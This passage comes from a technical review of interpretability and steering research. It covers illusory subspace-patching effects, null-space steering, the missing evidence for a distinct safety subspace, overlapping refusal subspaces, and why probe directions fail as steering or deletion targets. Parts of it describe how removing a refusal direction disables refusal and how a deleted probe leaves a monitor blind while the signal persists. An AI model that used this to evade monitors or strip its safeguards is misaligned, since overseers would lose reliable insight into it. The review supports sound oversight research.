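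*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports a less favourable comparison for AlphaSteer. Its proposed method achieved a better trade-off than AlphaSteer on three models, and AlphaSteer lost the most performance on Qwen 2.5 7B, where Sheng and colleagues had measured a drop of less than two points. The performance loss from a null-space constraint thus seems to depend on how researchers set it up and what they measure.

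### How patching can create an effect

AlphaEdit and AlphaSteer succeed if they change the model's behaviour as intended. Researchers who patch a subspace usually want to know whether the model itself uses that subspace. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a successful patch does not prove that the model uses it.

Suppose a layer has two units, x1 and x2, and its activation (x1, x2) is always (1, 0) or (−1, 0). The first unit carries a feature, but the output is y = x2, so the feature has no effect on the output and y is always 0 in normal operation.

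Now suppose we patch from (1, 0) into (−1, 0) along the direction (1, 1)/√2. The activations' projections on this direction are 1/√2 and −1/√2, which differ by √2. The patch therefore adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1), which changes (−1, 0) to (0, 1).

| Patch from (1, 0) into (−1, 0) | Resulting activation | y |
|---|---|---|
| x1 alone | (1, 0) | 0 |
| x2 alone | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
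| Along (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |

The two runs differ only in x1, but the diagonal patch transfers half of that difference to x2, where it affects the output. Someone who saw only the third row might conclude that the model uses this direction to pass on the feature.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used distributed alignment search to learn a direction in an MLP that lies between the inhibition heads and the mover heads. This MLP has 3,072 neurons, and its output matrix reduces their activity to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of that activity have no effect on the MLP's output. For comparison, they also learned a direction in the residual stream just after the same layer. Each cell gives the reduction in the score difference between the right name and the other name, then how often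 the model chose the other name.

| Patch | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% / 4.2% | 140.7% / 74.8% |
| Its read part alone | 13.5% / 0.2% | 127.5% / 63.1% |
| Whole activation | −8% / 0.0% | 123.6% / 54.8% |

In the MLP, removing the unread part eliminated most of the effect, and patching all the neurons slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the effect did not depend on anything the MLP had learned.

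The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect. It was harder to define which part of this direction later layers read, because every direction in the stream at that point was read by at least one later attention head. The researchers therefore counted only the 192 dimensions that the queries of three mover heads read. They recommend patching in the residual stream because all information at a token position has to pass through it.

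They also showed that patching one direction in an MLP's neuron activations is nearly equivalent to a rank-one edit of its output matrix. This would explain why researchers can successfully edit a fact in layers that do not seem to store it. An overseer who edits away an unwanted behaviour has therefore not shown where the model stored it.

#### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed distributed alignment search, and they think such directions reflect how a network really spreads information across its units.

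They also argue that the test can reject a direction that Makelov and colleagues accept. Their example is a network from the original paper that turns an input x into three units with values (x, 0, x). It outputs twice the second unit plus the third, so the output equals x. The third unit clearly carries the signal. Patching it from a run with input 5 into one with input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching only its read part changes the output to 1.8.

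The figure of 1.8 depends on Wu and colleagues leaving the read part at its own length, which is shorter than the original direction's. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, gives an output of 5. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5 after rescaling, so the test does not distinguish the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the three units swaps the directions' roles.

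Wu and colleagues also question the use of the score difference as a measure. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the score difference falls by about half, but the model still gives the same answer. They count finding a direction that changes 4.2% of answers as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues answer this kind of objection by pointing out that several components often contribute to one signal, and three that each halved the score difference would together change the answer.

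When Wu and colleagues ran the search themselves, the best directions changed the answer about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% of the time in the MLP, so the two groups largely agree on the measurements. For oversight, the result from patching the whole MLP matters more than the label, because it is evidence that the MLP does not normally pass on this signal. The dormant direction could still matter if an unusual input activated it.

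#### Unnatural activations

In the two-unit example, the patch produced (0, 1), an activation that never occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations away from their natural distribution. It distinguishes harmless shifts, such as those in a null space, from "pernicious" ones that activate hidden pathways. In the two-unit example, setting x1 to 7 would be harmless, but setting x2 to 1 would not.

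Checking the size of the activation would not catch the problem, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the same length. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes more generally that patching along one direction never changes an activation by more than patching the whole activation. The paper also observes that patching even the residual-stream direction had a larger effect than patching the whole activation, 140.7% against 123.6%. The model may use this direction, but the direction's measured effect can still be larger than anything the model does by itself.

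One possible safeguard is to choose subspaces differently. Huang and Hahn argue that their method avoids the illusion because it looks for subspaces that vary independently, rather than those with the largest patching effect. In the two-unit example, the projections on (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 are always equal in normal operation, so a method that looks for independence would not separate them. Another approach is to detect bad interventions afterwards. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides cases in which researchers know whether an intervention is pernicious, so they can use them to test detectors.

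### Does safety have a subspace of its own?

If safe behaviour depended on a separate subspace, developers could protect or strengthen that behaviour without affecting anything else. According to *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that one direction separates harmful from harmless prompts and that ablating it removes refusal. This is some evidence for a simple structure, but a direction that controls refusal can also affect other behaviour.

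In *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* (retitled more cautiously as *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* for ICLR 2026), Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a subspace in the weights. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and used singular value decomposition to find the main directions of the difference. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained model on maths problems or harmful responses and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions.

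Both kinds of update had larger effects along the main directions than along random ones, with greater increases in maths scores and harmfulness. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training has large effects along these directions, which are not specific to safety.

Another experiment tested whether harm could be filtered out of an update. Fine-tuning Qwen-2.5 3B on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples raised its maths accuracy from 61% to 73%, and its harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 5. At one level of filtering based on the safety-training directions, maths accuracy was 68% and harmfulness was 1.76. The model kept 58% of the gain in maths and 56% of the increase in harm, so the filter was hardly selective. Activations from harmful and harmless prompts also overlapped.

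These results are good evidence against using the main directions of safety training as a filter. But they cover five models with at most 7 billion parameters, and a safety subspace could still exist along directions this method does not find.

#### Effects on neighbouring behaviours

In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) measured how changing one behaviour affects others. Their main experiment used five categories of request that a model should refuse: harmful, copyrighted, sexual, deceptive and against policy. For each category, they gave the model the same requests with instructions to comply and with instructions to refuse. They subtracted one set of activations from the other and found the two directions along which the differences varied most.

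They then removed each category's two-dimensional subspace and measured the change in the log-probability of "REFUSE" minus that of "COMPLY".

| Model | Change for the same category | Average change for other categories | Change with random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

The interventions affected other categories at least 90% as much as the intended one. The design makes this likely, because every subspace came from a contrast between complying and refusing, and so probably contains the shared decision to refuse as well as anything specific to its category. Sharma and colleagues removed the directions most closely related to that decision before measuring how much the subspaces overlapped, but not before intervening. The table is good evidence that these five kinds of refusal share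 a mechanism, but weaker evidence that nobody could change them separately.

Some effects went mainly one way. In Gemma, removing the subspace for deceptive requests strongly affected refusals of harmful and sexual requests, but removing the subspaces for those requests had little effect on refusals of deceptive ones. The overlap score, which is the average squared cosine of the angles between two subspaces, predicted the size of these effects poorly. The correlation was about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B and about 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B. The largest effects occurred when two subspaces overlapped and the one removed was also closely aligned with the decision to refuse.

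Using a single direction per category had weaker effects and missed much of the overlap, while using more than two increased the side effects. This is consistent with Arditi and colleagues' finding, because one direction could carry the decision to refuse while others represent the reasons for it.

### Why a good detector may not steer or silence

An overseer who has a reliable probe might try to steer along its direction, or delete it. Suppose one unit holds a signal s plus noise n, and another holds only the same noise:

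x1 = s + n and x2 = n.

The best probe computes x1 − x2, which equals s exactly because subtracting x2 cancels the noise. Its direction is (1, −1)/√2, even though x2 alone carries no information about s.

Suppose a later component reads x1. Steering one unit along the probe direction raises x1 by only 0.71 and lowers x2 by the same amount, which could disturb any component that reads x2. The difference between the average activation when s is high and the average when s is low points along (1, 0), so steering one unit in that direction raises x1 by 1 and leaves x2 unchanged.

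Deletion works even less well. Removing the projection on the probe direction turns (s + n, n) into

(s/2 + n, s/2 + n).

The old probe now reads 0, but half of the signal is still in x1 and the other half has moved into x2. The overseer's monitor would show no signal, although later components could still use it. Deleting x1 would have removed the signal completely.

Experiments on language models show a similar difference. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions, from one that adjusts for noise in this way to the plain difference between averages. They tested three models on truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference between averages than the best direction for detection was. The exact best steering direction varied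 with the layer and the texts.

The gap between detection and control also varies between behaviours. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, the angle between the direction that best detects a behaviour and the one that best controls it was close to 0° for answer format and about 83° for hallucination. At 83°, a step along the detecting direction moves the activation only 12% as far along the controlling one, so the detecting direction is a poor starting point for controlling hallucination. Rotating the steering direction partly closed the gap, which suggests that better control may be possible.

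### Checking a targeted intervention

Repeating an intervention on random subspaces shows whether disruption alone could explain its effect. The comparison is fair only if the random subspaces remove about as much activity as the chosen one. Sharma and colleagues' learned subspaces had 147 to 319 times the effect of random ones, but the two kinds were matched only in number of dimensions. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional stream hold about 0.05% of an activation's squared length on average, and the learned ones may hold far more. Subspaces with similar variance, or subspaces fitted to an unrelated concept, would provide a stricter comparison.

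Loss on ordinary text can reveal general damage, as it did when Wang deleted two directions from the stream. Developers should also read what the model writes, because Suresh and Hariharan's edited models scored well on probabilities but produced incoherent text. Tests of a method like AlphaSteer need to include harmless prompts that differ from the ones used to set its constraint.

When testing other behaviours, developers should start with those closest to the target, because they are the most likely to change. With the fixed refusal vector, Llama-3.1-8B still solved 65% of school maths problems, down from 81%, but it answered only 4% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, down from 92.4%. A developer who tested only maths would have missed most of the harm.

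Finally, researchers can patch the subspace and its complement separately, holding the other fixed each time, and compare both results with patching the whole activation. If the model passes the signal through the subspace, the subspace patch should have nearly the full effect and the complement patch almost none. In the two-unit example, the subspace patch had an effect of 1, the complement patch −1 and the whole patch 0, so the first two effects were artificial and cancelled out. Later layers can still use a copy of the signal in the complement even when the complement is held fixed at one layer, so researchers also need to block that route, as Gurnee and colleagues did in their J-space swaps.
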